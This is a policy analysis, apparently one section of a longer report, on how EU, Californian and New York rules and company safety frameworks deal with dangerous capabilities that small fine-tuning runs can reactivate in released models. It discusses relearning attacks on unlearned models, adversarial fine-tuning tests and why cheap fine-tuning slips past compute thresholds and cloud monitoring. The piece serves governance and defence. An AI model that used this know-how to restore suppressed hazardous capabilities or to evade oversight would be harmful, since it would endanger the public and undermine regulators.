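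### Testing after release

Signatories agree to run quick tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose and justify in advance, such as after a set time or a set amount of further training. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all provide such grounds. If a planned change calls for a new assessment, signatories must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

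The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider's own fine-tuning, merging and rounding fall within the rules.

A signatory also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, it can skip the update if the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process.

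These duties depend heavily on what the developer has noticed. A developer that never looks for dormant capabilities may sincerely believe that nothing has changed and so not file the report.

The rule on similarly safe models has the same weakness. A model can qualify if it scores no higher than the earlier model on quick benchmarks and the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Suppose that regaining a dangerous skill takes 4,000 examples in the earlier model and 50 in the new one (the figures are invented). Their benchmark scores could still be identical, and the developer could claim the exemption unless it had measured the difference. The simplest fix would be to add a benchmark for how much training a model needs to regain a skill.

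Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums. These methods would mostly catch abilities that users had already found. Outside evaluators might catch them sooner, because signatories must usually give enough evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. However, a developer may provide that access through an ordinary API, which might not let evaluators fine-tune the model or read its internal activity.

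### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone other than the provider takes on a provider's duties by modifying a model. The European Commission says this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

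A common estimate for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens, takes 6 × 70 billion × 5 million, or about 2 × 10^18 operations. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about 1.6 million times more than the fine-tuning uses.

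Because the model is the same size in both runs, only the amount of text matters for the comparison. The modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The table compares this with the amount of training in earlier experiments, including some on models that had never properly learned the capability.

| Change to the model | New training text, as % of the original | Factor by which it falls short of the threshold |
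|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0 | No training involved |
| Fine-tuning in the example above | 0.00002 | 1.6 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models, which failed | 0.055 | 600 |
| Undoing Rathi and Radford's medical filter | Under 0.2 | Over 160 |
| Closing half the gap in Rust | 2.1 | 16 |
| Closing nine tenths of the gap in Rust | 13 | 2.6 |

Marosi and Antal filtered a programming language out of their model's training data, and even relearning most of it would not have reached the threshold. The model was trained on little text for its size, so the percentages could differ in a fully trained one, but ordinary fine-tuning falls too far short of the threshold for that to matter.

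The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning should not make anyone a provider, so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. One reason the guidelines give for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That division of labour works if the provider has tested what modest fine-tuning can do, as the Code requires, but it fails if the modifier has data or methods that the provider did not think of.

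In principle, the Commission could treat a small modification as significant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that computing power is not the only criterion. Someone who restored a weapons capability with a short training run might then count as a provider. But the FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, so nobody should rely on this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

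Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't say whether the compute from successive modifications is added together when applying the threshold. This omission matters little for reactivation, because the fine-tuner in the example would need about 1.6 million such runs to reach the threshold.

The guidelines also cover customers who fine-tune a model through a company's online service, and this less prominent part may matter more. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the company modified the model, and an important factor may be who controls the weights. If it decides the company did, the change falls under the company's own duties, however small it is. That would cover many commercial fine-tuning runs but not those on downloaded models.

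Another option is to decide whether a modified model counts as new by changes in its behaviour, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) do in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. This suits reactivation better, because a tiny training run can change behaviour a great deal. But someone would have to test each modified model, and the tests would have to cover the ability that had returned.

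### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, to December 2027 or later. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

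The power to evaluate models is the most useful one for dealing with dormant capabilities, because a regulator that can fine-tune a model doesn't have to rely on the developer to notice a change. But using this power takes skilled staff. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter published it in 2025, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

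### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

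Under the same law, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial and explain them in their frameworks, so one company could count the return of a suppressed ability while another counts only major upgrades. The law covers someone who fine-tunes another company's model only if they use enough computing power to qualify as a frontier developer themselves.

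New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The version they first passed required large developers to review their safety plans every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. A yearly review suits gradual progress, but it could miss a dormant capability that a customer brings back by fine-tuning a model in an afternoon.

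Congress has passed no equivalent. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A condition on deployment has the same weakness as a test at release unless it also covers later changes.

### What companies promise

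California's law and the EU's Code give legal weight to frameworks that companies write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do.

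Some early frameworks used elapsed time to decide when improvements from post-training required a new test. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which adjusts for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress. Such intervals make sense when a developer's methods improve steadily, but they do little to catch a safeguard that fails in a single training run the week after a test.

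Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Without a stated limit, an outsider can't tell whether a margin is large enough to cover, say, an ability that returns after 50 examples.

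Companies also leave themselves discretion over the most important decisions, saying, for example, that they "may consider" steps like pausing development. Some have weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The EU's Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers check their safeguards throughout a model's life, since attackers' methods can improve even if the model's capabilities stay the same. For suppressed capabilities, that would mean repeating the attack as well as the original benchmark.

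### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw or change a model when a suppressed capability returns. The Commission can order a recall of an open-weight model, but that will not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A company deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider what downloaders may do with them later.

Open-weight models in the systemic-risk class face the same safety duties as closed ones. Below that class, providers have no duty under these rules to test for systemic risks, even though smaller models can hold a good deal of hazardous knowledge that a developer might want to suppress. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^25 computing threshold. Yet before unlearning, the instruction-tuned version answered most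 of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

OpenAI took a more direct approach before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

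OpenAI's test is the right kind for an irreversible decision like releasing a model's weights, because it measures what the model can do after hostile training, whether the ability was dormant or newly learned. But the finding holds only for the data, tools and training methods OpenAI used, and anyone who downloads the weights can keep them until better data, tools or methods appear.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure a new model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, a reviewer might call each increase marginal, but after ten releases the total increase is 63%. Although a fixed limit avoids this, a company may then have to hold back a model when a slightly weaker one is already public.

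The evidence on relearning suggests that a cautious default for open-weight models is to treat a suppressed capability as present. Unlearning should count in favour of release only if retraining tests indicate that it erased the capability. Filtering the data before training offers stronger protection, but enough further training can defeat it too. The Code also suggests staging access, such as not publishing the weights at first. That helps most if selected testers can fine-tune the model in the meantime, since ordinary use would not reveal what a small amount of training brings back.

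### Governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that rules centred on the model will become less effective. They call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". These can come from giving a model more computing power when it is used, connecting it to tools or other software, or combining it with restricted assets such as classified data. In one example, a method that combines many attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini.

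They recommend better elicitation first. A developer should ask what someone could get out of the model with a given amount of resources and time, because nobody can establish the model's absolute limit. They would then add rules for systems built on models, the companies involved, AI agents that act with little supervision, and cloud services.

Most non-model gains add something the model lacked, but a dormant capability is already in the weights. The proposals therefore need to be tested separately against the costs of reactivation.

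Rules for companies would help with changes that a developer or hosting service makes to a model internally. Merging models or rounding their weights involves no training, so a computing threshold misses these changes, but a policy that requires a new check after each one would catch them. Goemans and colleagues accept that such rules struggle with open-weight models and can become a box-ticking exercise.

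Under their proposal for systems, a company that builds a product on someone else's model would share responsibility if the product is significantly more capable than the model alone. That criterion fits reactivation better than the EU's threshold, because it depends on the gain in capability rather than the effort behind it. But the company would have to discover the gain, and it may have no reason to look for a dormant ability.

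Cloud monitoring looks weaker. Providers could watch for unusual amounts of computing, but the 5-million-token example needs only about 90 minutes on one data-centre chip, assuming a plausible rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That would not stand out among a provider's ordinary jobs. Scanning the training data for dangerous content could help, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues brought back forgotten names with harmless questions that resembled the forgotten material only in sentence form. Goemans and colleagues think these signals work best alongside checks on who the customer is, and they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

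Critics reply that the base model still limits what any of these additions can achieve, and that the model remains the best place to intervene because many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. This reply is especially strong for dormant capabilities, because if training can bring an ability back from the weights, the developer could in principle have found it by doing the same training before release. Rules that require serious fine-tuning tests would therefore catch more of these cases than rules for cloud services.

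Goemans and colleagues do not want to replace model-level rules. They argue that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things even if the most capable model stays the same. Dormant capabilities are easy to reactivate, which supports this argument. If a skill returns after a few hundred examples, many people who could never have trained the model can use it. The argument is even stronger for withheld capabilities, since someone may later supply the missing knowledge through a search tool or a private dataset that the developer never had.

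Retesting is also a burden, and most of it would fall on people doing nothing dangerous. To catch the 5-million-token example, the EU would have to lower its threshold from a third of the computing used in the original training to about one five-millionth. The rule would then cover a shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on 10,000 customer conversations, along with most other commercial fine-tuning. The shop uses the same amount of computing as the 5-million-token example, so a computing threshold can't separate them.

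A quick check before any full test removes much of this burden. If each of 1,000 fine-tuned versions needed a 20-day evaluation, the total would be 20,000 working days. Under the retest rule worked out earlier, with its hypothetical error rates, only 67 versions would need full evaluation. That would cut the total to 1,340 days but miss two real problems. A hosting service could run the check itself, so a harmless customer would usually notice only a short delay.

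That arrangement does not extend to people who download a model and change it at home. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write poetry lacks the questions and expertise to test it for weapons knowledge, and publishing good test material could help an attacker. For those copies, the developer has to do the work before release.
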